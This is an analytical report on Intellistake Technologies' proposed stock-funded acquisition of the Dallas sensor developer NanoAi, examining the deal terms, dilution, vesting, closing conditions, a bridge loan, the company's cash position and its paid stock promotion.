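# Intellistake's agreement to acquire NanoAi for C$17 million in stock

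## The two companies and the August 2026 announcement

Intellistake Technologies Corp. is a small public company in Vancouver that develops AI software and runs computers for blockchain networks. NanoAi Technologies, of Dallas, develops sensors meant to detect disease, explosives and drugs in air. On 4 August 2026, Intellistake announced that it had agreed to buy NanoAi for C$17 million in shares. Intellistake would issue the shares as NanoAi reached revenue and contract milestones, according to BetaKit's *Intellistake to acquire Dallas-based NanoAi for $17 million in stock*.

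The companies signed the contract on 3 August, a day before the announcement, according to a release of 11 August (Intellistake, 2026). The release also said that NanoAi's founder, Craig Micklich, and a second NanoAi nominee would join Intellistake's board once the purchase was complete. On 22 October Intellistake (2026) still called the deal a "proposed acquisition" and warned that it might not go through on the current terms, or at all. Five days later the company launched a new website and brand identity built around NanoAi's detection platform, which it did not yet own (Intellistake, 2026).

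That gap between signing and owning is normal. A definitive agreement is a binding contract for a purchase, but ownership passes only at closing, after the parties have met the contract's conditions. Here, those conditions include verifying that NanoAi owns its intellectual property. Intellistake had a similar gap with Singularity Venture Hub, a digital-asset firm. It announced a non-binding letter of intent to buy the firm, also for shares, in October 2025 and signed a definitive agreement on 24 December. Intellistake's *Management's Discussion & Analysis* (2026), a report to shareholders dated 2 March, still listed that purchase as pending, with closing expected a quarter later than planned.

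Another condition is that the Canadian Securities Exchange (CSE), where Intellistake trades under the symbol ISTK, does not object to the deal. The CSE mostly serves small and young companies. It would be deciding only on the transaction, so its non-objection would not be evidence that the sensors work.

Standoff detection means identifying a substance from a distance. With common field methods, an operator swabs a surface and puts the swab into an instrument, or holds the instrument close to the object, so someone has to walk up to a suspected bomb. A sensor that worked from across a room would remove that step, which is the commercial case for NanoAi's newer product.

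Detecting explosives from a distance is hard because many of them evaporate very slowly, so only a few molecules reach the air where a sensor could catch them. NanoAi is not alone in trying. PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, reported that its researchers had detected the explosives nitroglycerin and RDX from several feet away, and that a company planned to sell a detector based on the laboratory's technology in 2025. BetaKit also said that standoff detectors are not new. Intellistake bases its case for the purchase on software, arguing that most operators have plenty of sensors but lack a program to combine the readings.

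Thomas (2026), in *Intellistake to Acquire a Texas Startup Innovating AI-Powered Nanotechnology*, quoted Intellistake's chief executive, Jason Dussault, on the aim of an "integrated sensor-to-decision capability", meaning a system that collects sensor readings, combines them and presents them to someone who has to act. Intellistake also pointed to a trillion-dollar US defence budget for 2026 and to a market for defence AI worth billions. Those figures describe government spending and are little help in judging how much of it might reach a company whose technology nobody has yet deployed commercially.

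### NanoAi, its founder and its two products

Most public information about Micklich's career comes from Intellistake, which has agreed to buy his company. Intellistake says he served 12 years as a US Navy SEAL and later worked as a managing director at Deutsche Bank and a senior vice president at Morgan Stanley. He holds a business degree in finance and an MBA. Intellistake also says he has led "the technology and business since 2018", from a laboratory bench experiment to a full sensing platform, and that he saw the need for airborne threat detection during his military service.

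For part of that period, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the work went on under the name of SOTECH Health, another Dallas company, of which Micklich was founder and chief executive. SOTECH worked with Shalini Prasad, a professor of bioengineering at the University of Texas at Dallas. Phillips Medisize, which helped design the device for manufacture, describes the work in its promotional *SOTECH Health Case Study*. Prasad's laboratory had a sensor for volatile organic compounds, chemicals that evaporate readily into air, and SOTECH was first exploring whether such a sensor could identify explosives and gunpowder for military use. In March 2020 Micklich suggested using it on human breath instead, and he recalls that the two teams had a new method of COVID-19 screening within three weeks.

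In 2021 SOTECH applied to the US Food and Drug Administration for emergency use authorization of the breath test, which would have allowed it to be sold during the public health emergency without the usual full approval. Micklich said that clinical studies had included more than 29,000 breath tests, according to Government Technology's *Biotech Company and University Developing COVID Breath Test*. In the same article, Sophia Koo, an infectious disease physician in Boston who had no part in the research, said that such a test could be useful but that the developers had to validate it well enough to show the results were reproducible. NanoAi's present emphasis on explosives returns to the original idea, after several years in which most of the reported testing concerned infection.

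The sensor's history also raises the question of who owns it. NBC DFW's *Rapid Breath Test for COVID-19 Developed in Dallas* reported that SOTECH had licensed the technology from the university. Medical Device Network added that SOTECH had spent 18 months improving the test under an agreement with the university that covered sponsored research and the assignment of intellectual property. *E.Co.Tech-electrochemical handheld breathalyzer COVID sensing technology* (Banga, Paul and colleagues, 2022), the scientific account of the sensor, includes Micklich among its authors and gives Sotech Health as the company affiliation. Intellistake now presents that paper as the science behind NanoAi, but its August release names only the university and the clinic where the testing took place, not SOTECH. There may be a simple explanation for how the rights passed from the university and SOTECH to NanoAi,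 such as a change of name or a transfer between companies with the same founder. But an acquirer would need to see the paperwork, so the condition about title to intellectual property is more than a formality.

In an April 2024 release from Carlsbad, California, NanoAi Technologies (2024) introduced the NanoAi Analyzer, a light, portable device that samples air or breath. The company listed viruses, industrial chemicals, illicit drugs and explosives among the things the device could detect, and hospitals, factories, airports, borders and the military among its users. The release gave no test results.

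Since the autumn, Intellistake has promoted NanoAi's standoff sensor rather than its portable Analyzer. Pulse 2.0's *Why Intellistake Is Buying NanoAi For Approximately C$17 Million* distinguished the Analyzer from the standoff technology, which NanoAi intends to build into wearables, entryways, drones and robots. The standoff sensor has a shorter record than the Analyzer and is at a much earlier stage. Until October 2026, NanoAi had shown it working only in bench-level tests, as Sterling (2026) pointed out in *NanoAi’s First Standoff Explosive Test Result, and Intellistake’s Unclosed Deal*.

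The Analyzer and the helmet sensor are easy to confuse, and the August publicity added to the confusion. Micklich spoke of "detection hardware" that had been tested in defence, law enforcement and healthcare, with more than 60,000 validation tests. Thomas described the Analyzer as a standoff device. But the 60,000 tests were for infection, with results in about 30 seconds, and Sterling warned readers not to mistake them for explosives tests. At most, they are evidence that the Analyzer can screen for disease, not that a sensor on a helmet can find a bomb ten feet away.

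### From flour to blockchain

The legal entity that is now Intellistake has changed its name three times. It began in Saskatchewan in September 2009 as Kenna Resources Ltd., moved its registration to British Columbia in 2014 and became LOOPShare Ltd. in June 2016. In November 2021 VGAN Brands Inc. completed a reverse takeover of LOOPShare, in which VGAN's owners gained control of the company and continued their business under its corporate identity. The company was renamed The Good Flour Corp. It became Intellistake Technologies on 4 July 2025, and its shares began trading under their current symbol five days later.

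Good Flour made gluten-free and allergen-free foods for households and restaurants, including baking flour, pizza flour, batter for fish and chips, pancake mix and a vegan cheese. The *Management's Discussion & Analysis* explains why the company gave up the business. The company had launched it when alternative meat, milk and cheese were attracting a great deal of consumer interest, but the sector then grew much more slowly than management had expected. Sales rose, but the company stayed unprofitable, and its revenue could not cover the cost of being a public company. The board also believed that its contacts and new management team could find better opportunities in decentralized AI and digital assets, though the flour business could not have tested that belief.

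Intellistake at first hoped to sell the food operation. It commissioned an independent valuation but found no deal, and decided to close the business. Manufacturing stopped on 19 December 2025. All but two of the food employees lost their jobs. The remaining two looked after the plant while the company sought a buyer for the equipment, trademarks and secret recipes.

Intellistake replaced its flour business with a plan for three lines of business. One is building custom "AI agents" for companies, which are programs that carry out specific tasks automatically. Intellistake planned to sell them as single projects or by subscription, and its first product is a suite called IntelliScope.

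Intellistake also runs validators. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, and a validator is one of the computers that check new transactions before they enter the record. On the networks that interest Intellistake, an operator must first lock up, or "stake", some of the network's tokens. The network pays rewards in tokens, and a larger stake brings more influence and larger rewards. Outsiders can also assign their tokens to an operator, who keeps a commission. By March 2026 Intellistake had staked about 969,000 of its own FET, the Fetch.ai network's token, along with 1,000,000 FET that belonged to others. It put the rewards for direct staking at roughly 5 to 8% a year and its commission at 8% of the rewards on outsiders' tokens.

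Intellistake's remaining line of business is buying tokens, which is hard to separate from running validators because the company stakes much of what it buys. It also holds stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the US dollar, and uses them to pay suppliers. Staking is riskier than keeping money on deposit, although Intellistake likened the income from staking to interest on a deposit. A depositor expects to get the same sum back, while a 10% fall in the price of FET would wipe out a year's reward. The company lists swings in cryptocurrency prices among its risks.

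### The securities commission's review

On 29 August 2025, eight weeks after changing its name, Intellistake published a corporate update "retracting and clarifying certain of our disclosure" (Intellistake, 2025). It attributed the update to a review by the British Columbia Securities Commission, the provincial securities regulator. The update covered its stage of development, use of AI, plans for blockchain infrastructure and exposure to digital assets. Intellistake did not report any finding of wrongdoing or any penalty, and a review that leads a company to correct its disclosure is neither.

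Intellistake called itself an early-stage technology company and said it had so far earned no revenue from its blockchain business lines. The past revenue figures in its listing statement, the document it had filed for the change of business in June, came from selling food. The company told investors that these figures did not apply to the new business and did not indicate its future performance. It had not yet agreed on any sale of the food operation and would keep running it in the meantime.

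The company said it intended to use AI to automate data checks and coordinate tasks within blockchain networks, and had no plans at the time for generative AI in a consumer product. Its training data consisted only of public blockchain data and open-source code. Its own engineers developed the technology with contractors and commercially available machine-learning libraries, and it held no exclusive licence to anyone else's AI. This account seems slightly inconsistent with another part of the same release, which presented IntelliScope as a tool for businesses such as renewable energy firms that need to assess land, regulations and environmental data.

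The company said it would buy standard equipment, set it up as validators and run them on cloud infrastructure with servers in North America and Europe. It would not manufacture hardware or develop its own blockchain. It described its shares as a way for investors to gain exposure to blockchain networks through an ordinary brokerage account, without handling tokens or cryptographic keys.

The company soon expanded beyond those lines of business. In July 2026, BetaKit reported, it took control of Gravity, which provides technology for prediction markets, where people trade on future events. That same month, it opened a trial of Austen, a platform that generates content with AI. The agreement with NanoAi followed within weeks and is a larger departure. As recently as March 2026, Intellistake had repeated that it did not intend to manufacture hardware, referring to blockchain equipment, which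 it can buy ready-made from established suppliers. No such supplier exists for NanoAi's standoff sensor, which NanoAi's own engineers are still developing.

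## The share agreement and its conditions

Intellistake would pay for all of NanoAi's securities entirely in its own shares. It has agreed to issue 34,106,412 shares at a deemed price of C$0.50 each, for a total of C$17,053,206. A deemed price is the value per share that the parties write into a contract, and it can differ from the shares' market price.

Sterling and Pulse 2.0 describe the terms without mentioning any adjustment to the number of shares if the market price moves, so the number appears to be fixed. NanoAi's owners would receive 34.1 million Intellistake shares regardless of their value at the time, and that value has changed a great deal.

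### What the shares are worth

On 30 June 2026, five weeks before the signing, Intellistake closed at C$0.26, its lowest price in 52 weeks, according to Google Finance's *Intellistake Technologies Corp*. The 52-week high was C$4.10, at which the same package would have been worth about C$140 million. The price more than doubled from its June low to C$0.57 at the close on 11 August, the day Intellistake published an overview of NanoAi's science.

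Investing.com's quotation page, *Intellistake Technologies Corp (ISTK)*, later showed a share price of C$0.18. The page is undated, but its 52-week high of C$2.39 and one-year loss of 91% fit only a date in the last weeks of 2026.

| Date | Price per share | Value of 34,106,412 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | C$0.26 | C$8.9 million |
| 3 August 2026 (deemed price) | C$0.50 | C$17.1 million |
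| 11 August 2026 | C$0.57 | C$19.4 million |
| Late 2026 (undated quotation) | C$0.18 | C$6.1 million |

There was probably no market close on the day of signing to compare with the deemed price, because Monday 3 August was the Civic Holiday. The Toronto exchanges did not open that day, as TMX Group's *Toronto Stock Exchange, TSX Venture Exchange, TSX Alpha Exchange and Montréal Exchange* (2026) had announced in July. Morningstar's *Is the Canadian Stock Market Open Today?* gives one list of holidays for those exchanges and the CSE. The last session before the signing would therefore have been Friday 31 July.

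Two weeks earlier, on 17 July, the shares closed at US$0.34 on the American over-the-counter market, according to StockAnalysis' *Intellistake Technologies Corp. (ISTKF)*. That would match the deemed price of C$0.50 only if a US dollar cost more than C$1.45, so the deemed price was probably a little above the market in mid-July. It was probably somewhat below the market a week after the announcement. The deemed price does not appear to have been chosen to inflate the deal's announced value, though the same package would have been valued at C$9 million in June.

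A high deemed price favours Intellistake's existing shareholders because the company issues fewer new shares for the same sum. At C$0.26, a C$17 million purchase would have required about 65.6 million shares, nearly twice as many as under the agreement. If the parties had the C$17 million in mind from the start, the July rally substantially reduced the dilution of existing holders.

Intellistake has about 148.2 million shares outstanding, and the fixed number of new shares would equal 23% of that. If NanoAi's owners earn all of them, the agreement values NanoAi at 23% of Intellistake, whatever the share price. Existing shareholders break even if NanoAi is worth that much. At C$0.57 a share, which values Intellistake at C$84 million, NanoAi would have to be worth C$19.4 million. At C$0.18 a share, it would have to be worth C$6.1 million.

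Outsiders have little information to judge whether NanoAi meets either requirement. The August overview covered the breath study, the helmet partnership and Micklich's career, but included no figures for NanoAi's revenue, profit or debts.

The market price is also only a rough guide to what the whole package would sell for. About 50,000 Intellistake shares traded on the CSE on an average day in mid-2026, according to Google Finance. At that rate, 34.1 million shares equal more than two and a half years of trading. NanoAi's owners could not sell nearly that many at the quoted price, even without the restrictions in the contract.

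If the purchase closes, Intellistake will record the shares it issues at their fair value on the day control passes, as the international accounting rules it follows require. Its accounts may therefore never show the C$17 million figure.

### How much of the company existing shareholders would give up

Calculating the dilution requires the number of existing shares, and published figures range from 108 million to about 151 million. The low figure is out of date. Stockwatch, a Canadian market-data site, printed 107,977,467 above its copy of Intellistake's August release, but the CSE had already given the same number in its bulletin on the company's change of business in 2025.

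Intellistake has since issued many more shares. In September 2025 it sold 6,609,196 units at C$0.87, each made up of a share and a warrant, which is a right to buy another new share at a set price. In November it sold 511,810 shares at C$2.54. Those two sales alone would take the share count past 115 million. Holders of warrants and options had also paid about C$960,000 for new shares by early September, and warrant holders paid a further C$2.17 million between October and 10 December, according to Intellistake's March report to shareholders.

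The best current share count is the 148,206,002 shares issued and outstanding listed on the CSE's page for the company, *Intellistake Technologies Corp*. Equibles' *ISTKF · Intellistake Technologies Corp. · Short Volume* gives the same number, rounded, alongside trading data that run to 12 November 2026.

The figure of 151 million comes from dividing the company's market value by its share price, and rounding may explain part of the gap. Google Finance's data for 30 June give a market value of C$39.31 million, which implies 151 million shares at C$0.26 each. But the same data show that the price fell 1.5 cents, or 5.36%, that day, which implies a close of C$0.265 and about 148 million shares. StockAnalysis' figures for July still imply 151 million. Another Google Finance quotation gives 126 million, which is hard to reconcile with the exchange's number.

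By the CSE's count, issuing all 34,106,412 shares would bring the total to 182,312,414, and NanoAi's owners would hold 18.7% of Intellistake. An investor with 1% today would end up with 0.81%. Using the old figure of 108 million existing shares, the sellers' stake would be 24%.

Shareholders could be diluted further, because the CSE lists another 70,522,062 shares as reserved for issuance, meaning that the company may have to issue them later, for instance to warrant holders. It is unclear whether these include the NanoAi shares. If Intellistake eventually issues every reserved share, today's shareholders would own about 68% of the company if the NanoAi shares are included and about 59% if they are not. Many of the reserved shares may never be issued, since holders have no reason to exercise a warrant when its exercise price is above the market price. The warrants from September 2025, for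 example, have an exercise price of C$1.08.

### Vesting, escrow and the board seats

NanoAi's owners would earn their 18.7% stake in Intellistake through performance vesting, which means they earn the shares only when NanoAi meets stated targets for future contracts and revenue.

Sterling and Pulse 2.0 do not report a minimum contract size, revenue figure or deadline for the vesting targets, and it is not clear whether NanoAi's owners would receive some of the shares for partly meeting them. Without these details, an investor cannot tell how hard the targets would be to meet. The purchase would be cautious if vesting required, for example, C$10 million of sensor sales within two years, but close to an ordinary one if a single small development contract were enough.

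It is also unclear what would happen to shares that NanoAi's owners fail to earn. Buyers commonly issue shares only as the seller meets each target, so unearned shares are never issued and dilute nobody. Another common arrangement is to issue all the shares at closing, place them with an escrow agent, and cancel any the seller has not earned by the deadline. Sterling writes that the shares are to be issued subject to the vesting milestones, which suggests but does not confirm gradual issue. The same article reports escrow, which would fit either arrangement, since a company can also put shares in escrow after the seller has earned them.

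The difference would matter most for voting. Sellers can often vote shares held in escrow, so with escrow NanoAi's owners might control nearly a fifth of the votes before NanoAi had sold anything. If the shares were issued gradually, the owners' voting power would grow with the business. For example, they would hold about 10% of the company if they earned half of the shares.

Escrow and trading limits serve a different purpose from vesting. Both delay selling. In an escrow, a third party holds the shares and releases them on set dates or events. A contractual trading limit restricts how many shares an owner may sell in a given period, or bars sales for a time. Only about 50,000 shares trade on a normal day, so a few owners selling quickly could push the price down sharply. The schedule therefore matters to existing shareholders, but it is also missing from the published accounts.

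Vesting moves one large risk to the sellers. If the standoff sensor never works well enough to sell, and the Analyzer doesn't sell either, NanoAi's owners should end up with few shares or none. This is a sensible way to pay for technology at this stage, because a deal without vesting would have given the sellers 18.7% of Intellistake based on a breath study and some bench tests.

Because the sellers are paid in Intellistake shares, they also take on risks unrelated to sensors. The share price depends on cryptocurrency tokens, prediction markets and AI software as well as on NanoAi, so a slump in digital assets could wipe out most of the payment's value even if the sellers met every target.

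Other risks stay with Intellistake's shareholders:

- **Money spent along the way.** Intellistake plans to lend NanoAi cash before closing and would own a company that still needs money for development afterwards. Vesting cancels shares, but it does not bring back cash.
- **Unprofitable sales.** The reported targets are contracts and revenue, with no mention of profit. A contract that costs more to fulfil than it pays could still count, and Intellistake would bear the loss.
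- **A rising share price.** The number of shares stays the same if the price goes up. At C$1.00, a fully earned package would cost existing holders C$34 million in value, although they would presumably mind less in that case.

The targets may also conflict with careful testing. The published terms do not tie the shares to the sensor's performance, such as its detection rate for explosives or its number of false alarms. Customers may require such tests before they buy, and military buyers usually do. But a contract to develop or try out a sensor can come long before proof that it works in the field, and might still count as a milestone.

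NanoAi would receive two board seats at closing, before earning its shares. Micklich would take one of them and would still have a direct interest in whether NanoAi met its targets. As a director of Intellistake, he could be involved in discussions about how much money to give NanoAi or whether it had met a milestone. Directors normally declare such an interest and abstain from the vote. He would also be useful on the board, since Intellistake has no record in sensors and would need a director who knows the product.

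### The four closing conditions

None of this takes effect until closing. Intellistake listed four conditions for closing in its August overview: satisfactory due diligence, an audit of NanoAi's financial statements, a minimum cash balance at Intellistake, and no objection from the CSE.

Due diligence is the buyer's investigation of what it is buying, which here includes NanoAi's title to its intellectual property. Because the technology came through the university and SOTECH Health, Intellistake would need to establish whether NanoAi owns the relevant patents or only has a licence to use them, whether any licence is exclusive, and whether it covers explosives as well as breath tests.

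Ownership of know-how is a separate problem because no public register records it. A method of coating a sensor, or a program that turns an electrical signal into a warning, may exist only in laboratory notebooks and a few engineers' memories. NanoAi would need agreements from its employees and contractors assigning that work to the company. The standoff sensor is newer than the technology in the 2022 breath study, so clean title to one would not establish title to the other.

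Intellistake would buy NanoAi itself rather than its individual assets, so NanoAi would not have to transfer each patent and contract to a new owner. Intellistake (2026) said in its October update that NanoAi would become a wholly owned subsidiary and keep its existing licence from Gentex, an American maker of military helmets. Lawyers would check for any debts or legal disputes, which would come with the company, and for licence terms that let the licensor withdraw if NanoAi changes owners.

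The audit would give Intellistake an independent check on NanoAi's revenue, what it owes, and whether it has recorded its spending properly. This matters for vesting because, if the sellers earn shares by increasing revenue, the parties need a reliable starting figure and a consistent rule for what counts as revenue. The audit would not test whether NanoAi's sensor works.

The cash condition is unusual because it applies to the buyer. Intellistake must maintain at least $2 million, presumably Canadian, since it reports in that currency. The condition makes sense for the sellers, who would be exchanging their company for Intellistake shares that would be worth little if Intellistake ran out of money soon after closing. Intellistake's loan to NanoAi would come out of the same cash, as Sterling noted, so lending before closing makes the condition harder to meet.

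The remaining condition is that the CSE does not object. An exchange looks at matters such as the number and price of the new shares, the new directors and the company's disclosure. Intellistake cannot waive this condition. Buyers can usually waive conditions that exist to protect them, so Intellistake might in principle close with some of its due diligence unfinished, but closing without confirming title to the technology would defeat the purpose of the purchase.

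### When the purchase was supposed to close

Accounts of the timetable differ. Intellistake's release of 11 August set a target of "within 60 days of the Definitive Agreement", subject to the conditions. Sixty days from 3 August is 2 October 2026. Sterling describes a target of 60 days after the parties satisfy all the conditions, in which case the 60-day period had not begun by mid-October.

The company's own wording deserves more weight, and by that wording Intellistake missed its target. The practical consequences are probably small, because the date was a target rather than a deadline and neither account mentions an outside date, after which many purchase contracts let either party withdraw. Sixty days was also an ambitious schedule for auditing a private company and investigating patents that originated at a university.

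Sterling reported that on 15 October, 73 days after the signing, Intellistake was still listing all four conditions. Companies often repeat wording from one release to the next, so this does not prove that there had been no progress. But small companies that depend on good news tend to announce progress, and Intellistake was issuing releases about NanoAi every few days that month.

### The Singularity Venture Hub purchase

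Intellistake's attempt to buy Singularity Venture Hub, also with shares, gives some idea of how long this can take. Singularity helps to launch blockchain projects, advises on them and manages digital assets, which totalled about US$90 million according to BriefGlance's *Intellistake Acquisition of Singularity Venture Hub Awaits Final Audit*. Intellistake had already signed an exclusive partnership with the firm in July 2025, under which Singularity would manage Intellistake's digital-asset operations.

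The letter of intent for Singularity, dated 29 September 2025, set a price of about C$25 million, or 14,044,943 shares at C$1.78 each. The binding contract followed on 24 December with the same price and number of shares, as Intellistake (2025) announced that day. The shares would be subject to escrow and trading restrictions, as in the NanoAi agreement, but the announced terms do not mention performance vesting, so Singularity's owners would apparently have earned their shares by closing the deal.

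At first the deemed price was close to the market price. The shares closed at C$1.74 on 30 December, the day of Intellistake's year-end review (Intellistake, 2025), making the package worth C$24.4 million. By 2 February 2026 they had fallen to C$0.73, according to market data in a release the next day (Intellistake, 2026), and the package was worth C$10.3 million. At the 30 June low it was worth C$3.7 million, about 15% of the headline price.

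The fall also explains why NanoAi's owners would receive 2.4 times as many shares as Singularity's, even though NanoAi's price is about a third lower. The deemed value of an Intellistake share fell by 72% in the months between the two contracts, so a share-funded purchase at a given price now dilutes existing holders more.

Intellistake announced on 22 January 2026, 29 days after signing the contract, that it had CSE approval. The main remaining step was an audit of Singularity's financial statements. BriefGlance reported that Intellistake expected to close within the quarter. The purchase was still pending on 2 March, when the company reported to shareholders.

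NanoAi also has to pass an audit. The delayed purchase shows that a deal can remain incomplete even after the parties sign a contract and the exchange approves it. But one delay is weak evidence about another purchase, and a digital-asset firm may be harder to audit than a sensor developer, because an auditor has to confirm who controls the tokens and what they are worth.

The fall in Intellistake's share price also gives sellers good reason to ask for more shares or to lose interest. Singularity's owners agreed to sell for C$25 million in shares priced at C$1.78, but at C$0.26 the same number of shares was worth less than C$4 million. The audit was the main condition left in that deal, and there is no evidence that the share price contributed to the delay. But NanoAi's owners have the same problem on a smaller scale, since at C$0.18 their package is worth 64% less than the headline C$17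 million.

If both purchases closed on their original terms and NanoAi met all its targets, Intellistake would issue about 48.2 million shares, and the sellers of the two companies would together own roughly a quarter of Intellistake. The letter of intent for Singularity also included a board seat for Mario Casiraghi, a member of Intellistake's advisory board. He and the two NanoAi nominees would be three new directors.

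### The status of both purchases in late 2026

Intellistake does not appear to have announced a closing, an amendment or a termination of the NanoAi agreement in November or early December 2026. On 23 November, the company's CSE page still referred to the "proposed acquisition of NanoAi".

The share count is more informative about the Singularity purchase than about the NanoAi one. Equibles' *Proposed Sales* listed 148,206,002 Intellistake shares in June 2026, and the CSE had the same number in late November. Completing the Singularity purchase should have added about 14 million shares, so it probably did not close in those months. It is unclear whether it had already closed in the spring, was still pending or had fallen through.

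The same reasoning is weaker for NanoAi. If Intellistake issues the shares only as NanoAi meets its targets, the purchase could close without immediately adding any shares. The share count on the exchange's page may also be out of date. It did not change over five months in which the share price rose well above C$0.20, the exercise price of some of the company's older warrants. One might have expected at least a few investors to exercise them in that time. They may have exercised them all earlier, or the exchange may have been slow to update its page.

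## The bridge loan, Intellistake's cash and paid promotion

Intellistake would pay for NanoAi in shares, but it has also agreed to lend the company up to US$1.3 million (about C$1.8 million at C$1.38 to the US dollar) before the acquisition closes. This is a bridge loan, which funds a company for a short time until a larger transaction is complete. It carries 10% annual interest and is due after one year. According to Pulse 2.0, the loan is meant to cover six months of NanoAi's corporate and development costs. That implies a budget of roughly US$217,000 a month, one of the few public clues to NanoAi's running costs.

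### How the loan would work

NanoAi would receive the first US$300,000 within two business days of both the CSE's non-objection to the deal and Intellistake's verification that NanoAi owns its intellectual property. It would then receive US$200,000 a month for five months if it met the milestones in a work plan, according to Sterling. These milestones, which are not public, are separate from the contract and revenue targets that would earn NanoAi's owners their shares.

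Paying in steps limits what Intellistake can lose. If NanoAi missed its first milestone, Intellistake would have only US$300,000 at risk. If NanoAi met every milestone, and the year ran from the first payment, NanoAi would owe about US$1.4 million at the end, including some US$105,000 in simple interest.

The money would run out about six months before the debt came due. If the purchase had closed by then, this would hardly matter, because Intellistake would be lending to its own subsidiary. Otherwise, because NanoAi has not yet deployed its technology commercially, it would probably need another investor or more time to repay Intellistake.

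Sterling found no figure for the amount advanced in the company's releases up to 15 October. There may have been no advance to report, because Intellistake still listed both events that trigger the first payment among its unmet conditions. A week later, Intellistake repeated that completion depended on the conditions announced in August. Unless the parties had changed the terms, a first advance would mean that the CSE did not object and that the title had passed Intellistake's checks. If no money had arrived by October, NanoAi was paying for its explosives tests from other funds.

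### What Intellistake could claim if the purchase failed

The loan is secured by a general security agreement over NanoAi's assets. Under such an agreement, a lender that isn't repaid can take or sell the borrower's property, which typically includes equipment, unpaid customer invoices and intellectual property. Intellistake would rank ahead of NanoAi's unsecured creditors, but probably behind any lender that had registered an earlier claim on the same assets.

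The resale value of those assets is hard to estimate. Laboratory equipment loses value quickly, and a half-developed sensor is worth much less without the engineers who understand it. Licences can also be difficult to sell, because many forbid a transfer without the licensor's consent. If NanoAi turned out not to own its technology, the purchase would probably fail and the security would be worth little. But title must be verified before the first payment, so Intellistake should not have lent anything by then.

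The security also gives Intellistake some bargaining power. A rival buyer would have to repay the loan or take on the debt with NanoAi. If NanoAi defaulted, Intellistake might obtain the technology without issuing any of the 34.1 million shares, but the people who built it would not be obliged to work for Intellistake.

The loan is about a tenth of the deal's C$17 million headline price, but closer to 30% of the value of the shares in the deal at the late-2026 price of C$0.18.

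### Intellistake's losses and where its cash came from

Intellistake has funded itself with money from investors. In June 2025 it sold shares at C$0.15 to raise up to C$2 million, and it settled C$932,764 of unpaid bills by giving its creditors shares and warrants. It sold more shares in September and November, and received cash when holders exercised warrants and options. The share sales and exercises brought in about C$12 million before fees from June 30 through December 31, 2025, based on Intellistake's March report to shareholders.

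Intellistake also has debt of its own, at the same 10% interest it would charge NanoAi. It had an unsecured loan of up to C$1.25 million, due in July 2025, which it turned into a debenture due in June 2028. The lender can convert the debenture into shares and warrants at C$0.155 a unit. Google Finance shows an interest expense of C$32,420 for the first quarter of 2026, roughly one quarter's interest on the full amount, so most of the debt was probably still outstanding.

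Intellistake's new businesses had earned very little by the spring of 2026. The company had revenue of C$281 and a net loss of C$4.8 million in the last quarter of 2025, and revenue of C$46,410 and a net loss of C$3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026.

Those losses overstate how fast Intellistake was spending cash, because they include large non-cash costs. Operations used US$1.91 million in the September 2025 quarter, US$1.51 million in the December quarter and US$1.25 million in the March 2026 quarter, according to Weiss Ratings, a financial data publisher. Weiss does not label the currency, but it appears to be US dollars. The losses it lists for late 2025 match the Canadian-dollar figures at C$1.38 or C$1.39 to the US dollar, and an investment outflow of 147,500 in early 2026 fits the US$150,000 that Intellistake put into a tokenized-securities firm that February.

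Cash use was falling but still far exceeded revenue. In its March report, Intellistake listed failure to raise enough capital as a risk and told shareholders to expect further sales of securities that would dilute their holdings.

### Testing the loan against the cash condition

Before making the loan, Intellistake needs enough cash to cover it and still hold the $2 million that the purchase requires.

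According to Weiss Ratings, Intellistake's cash grew by US$4.2 million over the last nine months of 2025. The company was paying bills in shares, so it probably started that period with little cash and would have ended the year with about C$5.8 million. Cash then fell by US$0.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, leaving roughly C$4.7 million on 31 March.

The table projects that balance under two scenarios, both excluding the NanoAi loan. In the first, Intellistake spends as much on operations as it did in the March quarter and receives no new financing. In the second, its cash falls by the same net amount as in that quarter, when it raised about US$0.6 million.

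| Date | No new financing | Financing at the March-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | C$4.7 million | C$4.7 million |
| 30 June 2026 | C$3.0 million | C$3.6 million |
| 30 September 2026 | C$1.3 million | C$2.5 million |
| 31 December 2026 | C$0.5 million short | C$1.4 million |

Without new financing, Intellistake's cash would have fallen below the C$2 million minimum in late August, within weeks of the agreement. If the company had kept raising money at the March-quarter pace, that would have happened in mid-November. With that financing, the first loan payment of about C$414,000 would have reduced the September balance from C$2.5 million to C$2.1 million, and the next monthly payment would have taken it below the minimum even with no other spending.

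Intellistake can afford the loan more easily if the purchase closes early. It would need about C$2.4 million on hand to make the first payment and still meet the condition the same day. To pay out the whole loan before closing, it would need to start with about C$6.7 million, assuming it spent at its March-quarter rate and took in no cash. That is more than it appears to have had at any quarter-end since its change of business.

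These estimates could easily be too pessimistic. In April 2026 Intellistake signed a software contract worth C$1.573 million, payable in stages, according to a release on Stockwatch. It could also have sold shares, cut its spending or sold some of its tokens. It treats its stablecoins as equivalent to cash, but whether they count towards the minimum depends on contract wording that is not public.

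The company's filings should settle the matter. Canadian rules gave it until late October to file audited accounts for the year to June 2026, and until the end of November to file accounts for the September quarter. Accounting standards also require a going-concern warning if there is serious doubt that a company can keep operating and pay its debts for at least the next year. For an investor, the September cash balance and any such warning would be more useful than all of these projections.

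Raising money now dilutes existing shareholders more. To raise C$2 million at September 2025's price of C$0.87, Intellistake had to issue about 2.3 million units. At C$0.18, it would have to issue 11.1 million shares. Warrants are also unlikely to bring in much cash while the share price is below their exercise prices. Intellistake therefore has a pressing reason to want a higher share price, and it has been paying for publicity.

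### The promotion contracts

Intellistake has hired several firms to promote its shares to investors. The table's information on the 2026 contracts comes from Sterling's account of the company's releases, and its information on the 2025 contracts comes from the sources discussed below the table. The newsletter publisher did not specify the currency of its 2025 fees, which were probably in US dollars.

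| Firm | Start or disclosure | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Financial Research | 23 July 2025 | $90,000 | One month |
| Freedom Financial Research | 12 August 2025 | $100,000 | One month |
| FSN | November 2025 | Up to C$260,000 plus tax | Not stated |
| Think Ink | 31 July 2026 | Up to US$30,000 | Not stated |
| Freedom Financial Research | Disclosed 4 August 2026 | US$125,000 | 30 days |
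| Think Ink | 7 October 2026 | Up to US$400,000 | 12 months |

Think Ink Marketing Data & Email Services is a Californian firm. Its current contract covers online advertising, YouTube distribution, social media and email newsletters, and its stated aim is to raise awareness of Intellistake and its securities. Intellistake announced the contract and the start of NanoAi's explosives tests in the same release on 8 October.

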